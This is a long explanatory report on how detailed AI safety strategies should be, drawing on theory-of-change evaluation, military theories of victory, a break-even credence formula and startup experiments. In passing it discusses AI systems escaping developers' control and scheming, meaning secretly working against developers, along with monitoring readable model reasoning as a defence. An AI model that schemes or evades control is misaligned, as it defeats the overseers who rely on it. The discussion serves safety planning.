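# How concrete should an AI safety strategy be before it is believed?

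## What counts as a concrete strategy

An AI safety strategy is a proposal for reducing the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. People who write these strategies worry mostly about very large harms, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping someone take down a power grid or build a weapon. The proposals include research programmes, company policies, laws and treaties. AI governance is the study of the rules and institutions that might steer AI. Critics often call short proposals too vague and the detail in long ones false precision.

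A strategy, whatever its length, is a prediction that certain actors will do certain things and that a danger will shrink as a result. Someone who proposes licensing large AI projects, for example, is predicting that a legislature will pass the law, that an agency will refuse some licences, that developers will not simply move abroad, and that the projects without licences were the dangerous ones. Carol Weiss made the same point about government in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995): "In a sense, all policy is theory." Anyone who adopts a policy holds that doing A will bring about B.

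### Theories of change and their mechanisms

Weiss worked in programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes do what their sponsors hope. Evaluators of anti-poverty schemes had spent decades measuring school attendance and unemployment, but often could not explain why these had or had not changed. Weiss proposed that evaluators first identify the "theory of change" behind a scheme, an account of how an action should lead, step by step, to an outcome.

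Weiss's example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. The theory, in short, is that training leads to jobs. Weiss split it into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear about the course, sign up and keep coming; the trainers have to teach well; the trainees have to absorb the lessons and then look for work; decently paid jobs have to exist nearby; employers have to hire the trainees, who have to stay. Many of these steps fail in practice, which Weiss said was why even the best courses raised employment among participants by only about 5 to 10 percent. The theory also assumes that the young people are out of work because they lack training. If the cause is instead a shortage of entry-level jobs in the local economy, even a perfectly run course may not raise employment.

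Evaluators often draw a programme as boxes joined by arrows, from activities to final outcomes. In *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide for federal evaluators, the theory of change explains how each box should lead to the next. The guide distinguishes assumptions, which are events or conditions that a link depends on, from risks, which are outside influences that may break it.

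Each arrow in a plan should stand for a mechanism, which is the reason one step produces the next, including why each actor would do its part. In *Unpacking Black Boxes*, Astbury and Leeuw (2010) say that evaluators commonly mistake the activity for the mechanism, and they borrow an illustration from Weiss's later work. Suppose pregnancies fall after a clinic starts offering contraceptive counselling. The counselling is the activity, and the mechanism might be the knowledge women gain from it, their new confidence in dealing with their partners, or the weakening of a taboo against family planning simply because the service exists. A health ministry that wants the same result elsewhere needs to know which, because a leaflet could provide the knowledge but probably wouldn't weaken the taboo. Mechanisms are also usually hidden and sensitive to context, as Astbury and Leeuw stress, so an arrow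 that held in one town may fail in the next.

The same goes for AI. "The company tests its model for dangerous abilities" describes an activity, but not a mechanism that would make the company test honestly when a bad result could delay it by months. Fear of a regulator would be such a mechanism, and so would an insurer's refusal to cover untested models.

### Theories of victory

Military strategists reached a similar idea independently. War colleges teach strategy as matching ends, ways and means. Brad Roberts, a nuclear policy specialist, objected in *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory* (War on the Rocks) that planners can match all three without saying why their actions should produce the outcome. He calls those reasons a theory of victory. Eliot Cohen, another strategist, put it more plainly as "why do we think this will work?", which Kevin Benson quotes in an article for the Modern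 War Institute (2023).

In *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) describe how to build a strategy. The strategist first identifies the conditions under which the enemy would stop fighting, then works out how to create them. For a war over Taiwan, they favour destroying the ships and aircraft that China would need to land and supply troops. China's leaders would then see that they could not win the island by fighting on, and would have reason to stop while they still had much to lose.

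Steve Heffington of the National War College, in the Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, treats the State Department's "theory of success", the Pentagon's "theory of victory" and the American aid agency's "theory of change" as the same idea. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, distinguishes a theory of military victory from a larger theory of political success. In his account, the United States went into Iraq in 2003 with the first but never connected it to the second. Its planners could explain how the Iraqi army would lose, but had no comparable account of what would come after.

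In AI governance, a theory of victory is a description of a lasting good end state together with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis, a research group, brought the term into the field with their 2024 essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, which sets demanding requirements for such a theory.

The end state has to make existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin) negligible, and keep it so for a very long time. Katzke and Bullock suggest an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. Nuclear deterrence does not qualify, since it works only as long as the governments with the weapons behave rationally. The end state must also leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop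 at once, and it has to prescribe action, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. Finally, the theory as a whole has to be robust: it has to work whether advanced AI comes early or late and whether the technical problems are easy or hard. Katzke and Bullock therefore expect a robust theory to be a set of conditionals, with different pairs of end state and strategy for different kinds of future.

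A strategy has a much wider scope than a theory of change, which can concern a single rule or grant. "Strategic vision" is a related but looser term. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, uses it for nine high-level views of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI.

Scope is separate from detail, though, so a proposal can meet Katzke and Bullock's criteria for a strategy and still leave a reader unable to tell who does what. One of the three candidates they examine is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. They judge it prescriptive, and plausible if somebody solves the problem of control. But they also call it "clearly underspecified" because it leaves open who should build it, when to give it power, and how to make it serve everyone's interests.

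### Five levels of specificity

The five-level scale below measures how much a proposal commits its author to. It was made for this report, because the literatures on evaluation, war and AI share no standard scale. The running example is a plan to prevent an unsafe training run, and all its figures are invented. A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a company produces a new AI model. It is unsafe if the model might have dangerous abilities before anyone can contain them.

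1. Aim. "AI should be developed safely."

2. Named action. Developers should test whether a model in training can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and should pause the run if it can.

3. Chain of steps. The company runs the break-in test at four fixed points in training. If the model succeeds, the company halts the run within a day. Its security staff then tighten the protections around the computers that hold the model, an outside laboratory checks their work, and only after that does training resume. As a result, no model with this ability sits on machines that an ordinary thief could rob.

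4. Mechanism for each step. The company tests honestly because a government inspector may repeat any test. It halts because the fine for carrying on is larger than the cost of the delay. The inspector would hear of a secret run because data centres must report every customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power. Domestic rivals cannot pull ahead during a pause, since the same law binds them, and foreign rivals are at least six months behind.

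5. Measurable conditions of failure. The plan has failed if inspectors find an unreported run above the limit in the first two years, or if a company trains on for more than a day after a model succeeds at the test. It has also failed if a model that could not break in during testing does so within six months of release, or if a foreign developer brings out an equally capable model during a domestic pause.

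Nobody can dispute the aim, which does not even include an actor. A named action lets a security expert ask whether breaking into a network is the right ability to test for. The chain of steps reveals a gap, since a model might gain that ability between two tests and be stolen before the second. The mechanisms let an economist check whether the fine really exceeds the cost of the delay, and let anyone who follows the industry challenge the claim about foreign rivals, which looks like the weakest in the plan. The conditions of failure let people discover, after the plan has started, that it is not working. Without them, a defender can dismiss each unreported run as an isolated lapse.

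A plan becomes a theory of change in Weiss's sense once it sets out a chain of steps, but the theory is incomplete until it also includes the mechanisms. Even the most specific version of this plan is not a theory of victory, because it has no end state. It doesn't specify what happens after the tenth pause, or when the danger would be over.

The scale measures how much the author has stated, not whether the statements are true. Even a foolish plan can have clearly measurable conditions of failure. Proposals can also be more concrete in some parts than in others. If a proposal covers the test in detail but has nothing on rivals, rating each part separately is more useful than giving the whole a single grade.

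### Vague, general, uncertain, conditional

A plan is concrete unless it is vague. It can be general, uncertain, or dependent on events and still be concrete, though people sometimes say "vague" when they mean one of those things.

A plan is vague when nobody could tell whether an actor had carried it out. "Companies should take appropriate care with powerful models" is vague because two honest people could watch the same company for a year and disagree about whether it had complied. Weiss anticipated that evaluators may encounter theories of change too loosely constructed to test clearly. She recommended that people who write these theories state what they do not mean and do not assume, as well as what they do.

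A general statement covers many cases, and it can still be precise. "No company may start any training run above this amount of computing power without a licence" covers every company and every run, and its meaning is clear. Weiss found that the community programmes of her day rested on several assumptions, including that about half a million dollars a year would make a significant difference to a poor neighbourhood. That assumption applied to a whole class of programmes, and an evaluator could check it, given some agreement on what a significant difference is.

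A claim can be completely specific and still very doubtful. In Heffington's example, the United States sails an aircraft carrier group through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese military flights near the island. Beijing takes this as a sign of American resolve, so American threats become more credible and an attack on Taiwan becomes less likely. Heffington says that this is only a hypothesis, and that Beijing might see an empty display instead. But the example specifies the action, the expected reaction and the reason for it, so an analyst can look up how China responded to earlier passages. The honest way to express this kind of doubt is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who gives a 30 percent credence to "rival companies will honour the pause" is being both uncertain and concrete. If they write instead that rivals "may be expected to show restraint", the reader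 can't tell how much they doubt it.

A conditional plan specifies different actions for different circumstances. The sets of conditionals that Katzke and Bullock recommend are one example, and the test-and-pause rule above is another. Such a plan can still be concrete as long as its conditions are clear. "If the model breaks into the test network, we halt within a day" is concrete enough. "If things start to look dangerous, we will slow down" is too vague, because a developer could do almost anything and still claim to have kept the promise.

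### Calls for published plans

An early and blunt demand for concreteness in AI safety came in December 2022. OpenAI had recently published its approach to alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with the approach, which relied on using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had stated it. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

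The reason Bensinger gave for wanting a plan was that writing one forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that new information has overturned one. It was not that events would follow the plan. His challenge allowed for most of the distinctions above, since the plan was "possibly a branching one" and companies could blur the sensitive parts. He would not accept a promise to work out how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across the board) and then be especially conscientious about safety once it existed.

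Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan. A commenter on the post thought it more likely that both had done a lot of strategic thinking without reaching a consensus or writing it down. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart, which is a fair argument for publishing strategies.

Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the complaint more urgently in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI system could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company, and he had found no public plan for that case that was detailed enough for the stakes. He considered the safety policies some companies had published a step in the right direction, but too coarse. He wanted companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them.

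Hobbhahn then sketched a minimal plan of his own and listed its faults, including an inconsistency. He had assumed a company that would accept a delay of no more than three months, but had also asked it to bear higher costs to keep its models' written reasoning readable by humans. A company so unwilling to wait might be just as unwilling to bear those costs. Bensinger had expected a written plan to expose this sort of conflict, and Hobbhahn's did, even in a post he called "low-effort". Neither man said how much detail would be enough, and people in the field still disagree about whether anyone needs a full plan at all.

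## Deciding how much detail to ask for

Before deciding how much detail to ask for, someone judging a strategy should work out what accepting it would commit people to and whether they could undo it. Suppose a foundation officer with $50,000 to give away and a legislator voting on a permanent law both read the same proposal for inspecting AI companies. The officer risks a small sum and can decline to renew the grant. The legislator should ask for more detail, because the law would create an agency that may outlast everyone who voted for it.

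How much detail to ask for also depends on whether the author is offering a complete plan or a marginal improvement. Better locks on a data centre help a little even if every other safety measure fails, so someone can propose them without explaining how the world becomes safe. An author who wants governments to follow one particular route to safety should explain how it gets there, because governments that take that route will neglect others.

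Some details can't be known yet. In 2026, for example, no one can write the exact test that a 2030 model should pass, so an author who includes one is guessing. But the author can still specify who will write the test, by when, and what companies must do in the meantime.

### The break-even credence

Suppose that a plan either works or fails. If it works, the world is better off by an amount B than if the judge had refused it. If it fails, the world is worse off by C. A judge whose credence in success is p can expect this much from accepting:

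pB − (1 − p)C

Refusing gives zero. Accepting is the better bet when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as saying that p(B + C) is larger than C. The credence at which the judge breaks even is therefore

p* = C/(B + C)

A pilot might place a government inspector at one AI company for six months to repeat its safety tests. If the pilot fails, the government has wasted some salaries, so C is 1. If it works, other companies adopt the practice, and B is 20. The break-even credence is 1/21, or about 5 percent. A law that permanently empowers an agency to stop any training run might also be worth 20 if it works. If it fails, it may drive developers to countries without inspectors and leave behind an agency that nobody can abolish, so C is 10. The break-even credence is then 10/30, or about 33 percent. These figures are invented, and the break-even credence depends only on the ratio of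 C to B.

The law needs a more detailed proposal than the pilot because its threshold is higher. Suppose a judge who has read only the named action thinks one in ten proposals of this kind works. That is enough to justify the pilot, and asking for a mechanism behind every step would only delay a pilot the judge is going to support anyway. But it is far too little for the law. To get from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 2, the judge needs evidence that is four and a half times as likely to appear if the plan is sound as if it is unsound. Anyone can name an action, so the judge needs something harder to produce for an unsound plan, and a mechanism for each step can be strong enough evidence if somebody checks it. For example, an author whose proposed fine is too small to deter a company will have trouble showing that it would.

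The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on the value of scrutiny, which is what an adviser who always knew whether a plan would work would be worth. Below the break-even credence, the judge would refuse the plan without advice, so the adviser helps by identifying the plans that would succeed, which is worth pB on average. Above it, the judge would accept the plan, so the adviser helps by preventing failures, which is worth (1 − p)C on average. The advice is worth most at the break-even point, where both expressions equal BC/(B + C). This maximum is 0.95 for the pilot and 6.7 for the law, about seven times as much. Real scrutiny is fallible and worth less, but the judge can still justify spending several times as much effort on the law as on the pilot.

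A judge can also ask for a different plan instead of a more detailed one, such as a version of the law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. That version would do less damage if it failed, though it might also bring less benefit if it succeeded.

| Proposal | B | C | Break-even credence | Most that perfect advice could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pilot | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
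| Permanent law | 20 | 10 | 33% | 6.7 |
| Same law, expiring after three years | 15 | 3 | 17% | 2.5 |

People who worry about extinction can misuse this formula. If they set B, the survival of humanity, at 1,000 and C at 10, the break-even credence is 1 percent and almost any plan passes. But people can say the same of rival plans, and a legislature may have the time and goodwill for only one. B should therefore be the gain over the best other use of the same opportunity, and C should include the loss of that other use. C can also be enormous. A company that wants to hand its safety research to an AI system it doesn't fully trust might be risking 1,000 to gain 20, and would need a credence of 98 percent.

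Conditions of failure need particular care when a measure is irreversible. If the warning sign can appear only after the commitment, people will discover a mistake too late to correct it. Anyone judging a permanent law should ask for signs that could appear earlier, in a trial or a first stage. Estimating p is a separate job, and so is choosing between fixed rules and open standards when drafting the law.

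### Playbooks, plans and options

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that people worried about misaligned AI could manage for now with a "playbook" instead of a plan. Someone starting a company needs a plan, he reasoned, because there will certainly be no company without several deliberate steps. He thought AI risk was different because humanity had a real, though inadequate, chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. People could then improve the odds with separate plays.

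Karnofsky picked four measures: alignment research, standards with monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and information security. He favoured measures where some success helps a little and a lot of success helps a lot, even if people badly neglect the rest. He gave a deliberately modest example of success with standards, in which several leading companies volunteer not to release a model that can copy itself and survive on its own without strong evidence that it is secure and aligned. The companies can pick a lenient auditor and can abandon the standard with no penalty beyond having to disclose it. Karnofsky still expected such a standard to make reckless development more of a nuisance, which would push companies to invest in safety.

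For most of this playbook C is small, so a named action with a rough reason is enough detail. Supporting a careful AI company is the exception. Karnofsky called it the trickiest of the four, with the greatest downside, because such a company can do almost unlimited harm and its leaders can always argue for racing now to do good later. He also disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic. A judge who accepts the playbook in general should still demand much more detail from anyone who wants help to build a leading AI company.

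Hobbhahn had read an earlier list of Karnofsky's before he called for published plans. He found it insufficient for the stakes, though he granted that Karnofsky had never meant it as a full plan. He thought models were becoming so capable that acting without a clear plan was now irresponsible. The two men have different expectations of how AI development will go by default. Separate improvements add up if it will probably go tolerably well. But if it will go badly unless a company gets several things right in a short time, a list that omits one of them may be worth very little.

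Hobbhahn had described part of his own sketch as absolutely required. One commenter questioned this for one item, a second line of defence against scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers). The commenter thought that if a company kept its model's reasoning readable and monitored it, the first model to speed up safety research would very likely not be scheming successfully, even without a second line. Hobbhahn conceded the point. He had meant that leaving the item out would raise the risk above what he thought humanity should take, not that catastrophe would follow.

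After that concession, Hobbhahn's sketch looks more like Karnofsky's playbook with a stricter limit on risk. Anyone who proposes a plan should be able to identify the steps whose failure would make the whole plan fail, and a judge should ask for the most detail on those steps. Another commenter noticed that Hobbhahn's sketch assumed governments would not act in time, and wanted a second plan for the case where they do. Since nobody knew which case would arise, the request was reasonable, and more useful than asking for further detail on the first case.

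Séb Krier, a policy specialist who once worked for the British government, objects to large advance plans in general. In July 2026 he criticised Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which governments slow AI development. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length. Krier wrote that the strategies governments actually draft leave plenty of options open. He thought a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles might suit a very narrow question, but that one for AI and the whole economy ends up resembling the worst kinds of central planning. He would rely on the trial and error that societies have always used, except for a few risks, such as biosecurity, that warrant precautions.

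The Plan A team replied that their slowdown would give everyone ten more years for trial and error. They added that the planners of the Normandy invasion knew events would depart from their plans but still needed the plans. The team also reported that, while writing the scenario, they kept finding that ideas they liked contradicted other parts of it. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* was not persuaded that Krier had misrepresented the team. Someone could fully understand the proposal and still think it fixed too much in advance.

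Much of this disagreement is about C. Krier feared that monitoring devices on data-centre networks, and the power to shut down 90 percent of the computing used for training, would be very useful to a repressive government. The Plan A team answered that the American president can already commandeer a company or block its exports, so their plan would add little to the danger. If Krier is right, C is large and perhaps permanent, and the plan needs a high credence. Whoever judges the plan needs to know who could misuse the devices and how a later legislature could remove them. More detail about the economics of the slowdown would not settle the disagreement about C.

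Keeping options open takes work, and an author can describe that work as concretely as any other. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their capacity to act. They warn that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond in proportion. A promise to stay flexible is vague on its own, so a judge can ask anyone who wants to preserve options, including Winter and Bullock, which options those are, what it takes to maintain each one, and when each would lapse.

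Bensinger discussed the opposite danger in a 2022 argument about "pivotal acts", single decisive actions that would stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. His opponent pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, and rarely by heroics, and argued that looking for one decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidier one that is harder to solve. Bensinger granted that rushing to premature concreteness is an error. But he thought that effective altruists, the movement from which much AI safety work grew, had mostly erred by being too vague. He thought this had let them avoid trade-offs and unpleasant facts, and he doubted that the resulting optimism had much basis. Another participant was open to the idea that small changes add up, but had seen many plans that sounded helpful and would not end the danger even if people carried out all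 of them.

Bensinger did not count vague plans and premature ones, so his view of which is more common remains an impression. It is easier to compare the harm done by asking for too much detail with the harm done by asking for too little. Demanding too much detail about a cheap pilot project delays it by a few months, whereas demanding too little about a permanent law may burden a country with it for decades. Karnofsky's standard suits the pilot project. Hobbhahn's suits a company that is about to let AI systems do its research, because the company may have little time to notice a mistake.

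### Evidence that explicit plans help

Nobody has run a randomised trial of AI strategies. The closest experiments are on people starting businesses, who also have to act before they know much.

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and taught both the same tools, including a one-page chart of a firm's customers, costs and sources of revenue. The control group filled in the chart and discussed it. The treated group also had to explain why the parts of the chart would create value for customers, derive hypotheses from that explanation and test them. The treated founders performed better and switched to a different idea more often.

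Three of the original researchers and several colleagues then repeated the experiment in Milan, Turin and London. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) pooled all four trials, with 759 firms. One treated founder in London, who sold consumer electronics, had a theory that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and he was soon selling 5,000 a month.

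Across the four trials, 34 percent of the firms abandoned their projects during the study. The training raised the chance of abandonment by 9.8 percentage points, and treated firms stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. It also made founders 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change to their product or customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The larger sample did not replicate the 2020 finding that treated founders make more radical changes overall.

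Treated firms earned about €7,000 more in revenue, compared with an average of about €15,750. If the training had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the result for revenue is considerably less reliable than the one for quitting, because revenue was very uneven, with many firms earning nothing and one earning almost €1.5 million.

Founders might have quit more often because the training made them too critical. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, checked this with 382 entrepreneurs from Milan and Turin. Outside experts did not give significantly higher scores to the projects that treated founders dropped than to those the control group dropped, and the two sets of dropped projects were about equally likely to have raised outside money. About five years later,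 the control group had the higher rate of quitting, and more of the treated founders' projects had become actual ventures. The treated founders seem to have mostly recognised their bad projects sooner.

These trials combined stating a theory with testing it. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by assigning 151 Tanzanian agricultural entrepreneurs to one of two courses. Both taught people to test hypotheses, but only one had them first write down how the parts of the business were supposed to work together. About a tenth of each group quit. Over 15 months the theory group made roughly $1,500 more profit per business, in a country where the average annual income is about $1,100. The difference in revenue was less certain. Members of the theory group were also 24 percentage points more likely to change both the core of the business and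 its day-to-day operations, while the others tended to change only one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the theory group better understood how the parts depended on each other. Hobbhahn got a similar benefit when he noticed that two assumptions in his own sketch conflicted.

In a British experiment, Novelli and Spina (2021), in *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, found that the method helped firms whose strategy was already well developed. Firms at an earlier stage began to reconsider the core of their business, became more uncertain and did worse than the control group in the short run. Funders who demand a full set of mechanisms from a researcher who is still choosing a problem may cause similar setbacks.

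Disciplines other than theory are useful too. Bocconi University describes a trial in which some of 308 Italian founders learned to think like scientists, others learned to think like designers who set out to shape the future, and the rest received standard training. The founders trained to think like designers tended to persist through obstacles. Those trained to think like scientists gave up sooner but had higher average revenue.

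The evidence on written business plans is weaker. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), in *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, combined earlier studies of small firms and concluded that planning helps, though it helps new firms less, and that national culture also affects the benefit. They recommended planning and learning at the same time. Most studies of this kind can't show whether plans improve firms or whether well-run firms write more plans. IESE's *The power of planning for entrepreneurs* (2015) describes an American survey in which McCann and Vroom found a narrower benefit, that planning helps founders judge their chances more accurately.

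An investor who reads a business plan may learn much less from it than its author did. In *Form or Substance*, Kirsch, Goldfarb and Gera (2009) examined 722 funding requests to one American venture capital firm, which funded 58 of them. Whether a request included a business plan, and what the plan said, did little to explain which ones the firm funded. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2009), the companies dated from the dot-com boom, and Kirsch advised founders to spend their time on almost anything other than writing a plan. The study suggests that experienced investors learned little from a document that any applicant could write. It does not show that planning is useless, because it did not measure which companies later succeeded.

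The largest body of experiments is on personal plans. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as "if it is seven o'clock, I will go for a run". People who made such plans did better by 0.65 standard deviations, which puts the average planner ahead of about 74 percent of people without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer updated the work in 2024 with 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome measured. At the lower figure, the average planner is ahead of about 61 percent. The useful part is tying a specific cue to a specific response, as the rule to halt a training run within a day of a successful break-in does.

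Research funding provides the best evidence against demanding detail. The American National Institutes of Health mostly fund projects that scientists specify in advance, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists and lets them decide what to do. According to Nintil, a research blog, the institute renews more than 80 percent of its investigators, gives the rest two years of money while they look for other support, and funds people for a median of 16 years. A scientist with a standard government grant starts with about a 30 percent chance of renewal.

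Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes. They estimated that Hughes support increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number in the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work. The institute did not choose the investigators at random, and besides asking for less detail, its support differed in length and tolerance of failure. Still, the result fits the idea that a funder who wants discoveries should not make scientists describe them in advance.

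### What carries over to one-off strategies

A founder with a wrong theory finds out within weeks, when customers don't buy, but a government that signs a treaty on AI may wait years to learn whether the theory behind it was right, and can never observe what would have happened if it hadn't signed. So the business trials support writing down the theory and testing the parts that are easy to test. They give little reason to believe that a detailed plan will unfold as written, since the founders in the treatment group gained partly by abandoning their plans.

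The case for stating a theory may be even stronger where there are no past data. *Theory-Driven Strategic Management Decisions*, by Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro, analyses such decisions mathematically and shows that choosing a good theory can matter more than finding the perfect answer to the wrong problem. An AI strategist would be solving the wrong problem if they calculated the ideal limit on computing power when the real danger came from cheap improvements in software. However, the paper's argument is based on a model, not on observations of people deciding whether to regulate.

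The results on if-then plans apply less well to AI safety strategies than they seem to. A runner makes a plan for a goal she already has, and nobody profits if she skips a run. A company that promises to halt a training run may stand to lose several billion dollars by stopping, and a foreign government never agreed to the plan. A clear cue makes a promise harder to overlook but doesn't give anyone a motive to keep it. Someone judging a strategy therefore has to ask what mechanisms would make the parties follow it, which the psychologists running these experiments didn't need to do.

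The Hughes result applies to research agendas but hardly at all to laws. If a scientist wants three years to study how AI systems form goals, a funder can reasonably ask about her record and when someone will review the work, and let her choose the experiments. A failed project costs three years' salary. If an agency sought powers over a whole industry by offering its record instead of a mechanism, it would be asking the public to accept a far larger C.

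Refusal also has different consequences for startup ideas and AI safety plans. In the model that Camuffo and colleagues use to interpret their trials, a founder commits to an idea if its chance of success exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, the founder moves to another idea that looks likely to pass, or gives up if there is none. Giving up is fairly safe, because the founder can take a job. People who turn down every AI safety plan still have to live with AI, and if the danger is growing, each refusal loses time. A judge who turns down a plan as too vague should therefore tell the author which missing detail would change the decision, and how long there is to supply it.

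## Writing out the steps from action to outcome

Programme evaluators help authors notice missing details by having them write the plan backwards. The author starts with the outcome, asks what would have to be true just before it, asks the same about that condition, and continues until reaching something an actor could do now. Taplin and Clark (2012), in *Theory of Change Basics*, call this backwards mapping. They postpone discussing activities until the whole chain of conditions is written down, so that a favourite project is included only if one of those conditions depends on it.

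Working backwards from the outcome reveals a flaw in the test-and-pause plan. The intended outcome is that no model able to break into a well-defended network is stored on machines an ordinary thief could steal from, so the company must strengthen its security before a model gains that ability. But the plan, written forwards, had the company test the model, halt, and only then improve security. If the improvements take six weeks, a thief has six weeks to steal a model that can already break into networks. The company needs an earlier warning, such as a test for some weaker skill that usually appears first.

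The middle of a chain is usually the hardest part to write. In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach*, Connell and Kubisch discuss projects that tried to improve whole poor neighbourhoods. People on these projects agreed easily on long-term goals and could describe their first activities, but struggled to connect the two. A common answer to questions about the fifth year was "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

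In one example, a neighbourhood sets up an education task force, the task force gets schools to change how they work, and pupils do better. Research on school reform supports the last step, but there is much less evidence that a task force can change the schools. People also lose money or jobs in the middle steps, so naming those steps starts arguments that a goal like "better education" doesn't. In a plan for AI, the equivalent may be the step where a company gives up its lead.

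Connell and Kubisch recommend drawing on several kinds of knowledge. If the goal is less crime, police experts may propose more patrols, planners may want to tear down abandoned houses, family therapists may want to support teenagers from violent homes, and residents may know who the drug dealers are. An author who has worked only in computer security should likewise show the chain of steps to someone who knows how legislatures work.

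### What to record for each step

Each step needs six entries. The example below, with invented details, is the rule that data centres report their large customers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Companies that run data centres |
| Action | Tell the regulator within a week about any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power |
| Reason to act | The fine for hiding a customer is ten times what the customer pays |
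| Condition | Nobody can train a dangerous model with less computing power than the limit |
| Evidence for the condition | Every model that has broken into the test network so far needed more |
| Sign of failure | A model that needed less breaks into the test network |

The completed table shows a weakness in the evidence, which is all about past models. Better software lets developers do more with the same computing power, so the sign of failure will probably appear eventually, and the rule needs a date for reviewing the limit.

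A plan has to bring about some conditions and assumes others. In Taplin and Clark's example, a jobs programme may have to create decent jobs, but it assumes that the buses to work will keep running. The plan's author should record both kinds of condition, since the programme would also fail without buses. Taplin and Clark want every measure of success to specify who or what will change, how many of them, to what level and by when. For better-equipped classrooms, the measure might be that 8 of 12 classrooms get two new computers and a new set of books within a year.

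The author should then mark the critical steps, the ones whose failure makes the whole plan fail. The author can find them by crossing out each step in turn and checking whether the outcome could still happen. In the test-and-pause plan, the company's security work may still be good enough even if the outside laboratory never checks it. But the test is critical, because if it misses the model's ability to break into networks, the company never halts.

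### Why explaining a mechanism helps

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people's sense of how well they understand how things work is unreliable, so authors who feel they understand their plan well enough to skip this exercise may be wrong. In the study, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, and their ratings of their own understanding fell. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have found it in experts as well as novices.

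*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts interact. Similarly, someone can know exactly what a licensing law is for without knowing what would make a company apply for a licence.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues extended this work to public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and had each person explain how two of them work. After the explanations, average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 people who had stated their positions beforehand, views also became slightly more moderate, moving from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most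 extreme).

A second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's opinion of it. Only the people who explained became more moderate. In a third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the policy. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained how the policy works were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

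Later studies have not replicated the finding about moderation. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and ran versions of the third with 343. Participants again reported understanding less after explaining, but their positions did not become more moderate. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found more extreme positions among people who had set out their understanding of a policy. *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists both attempts as failures.

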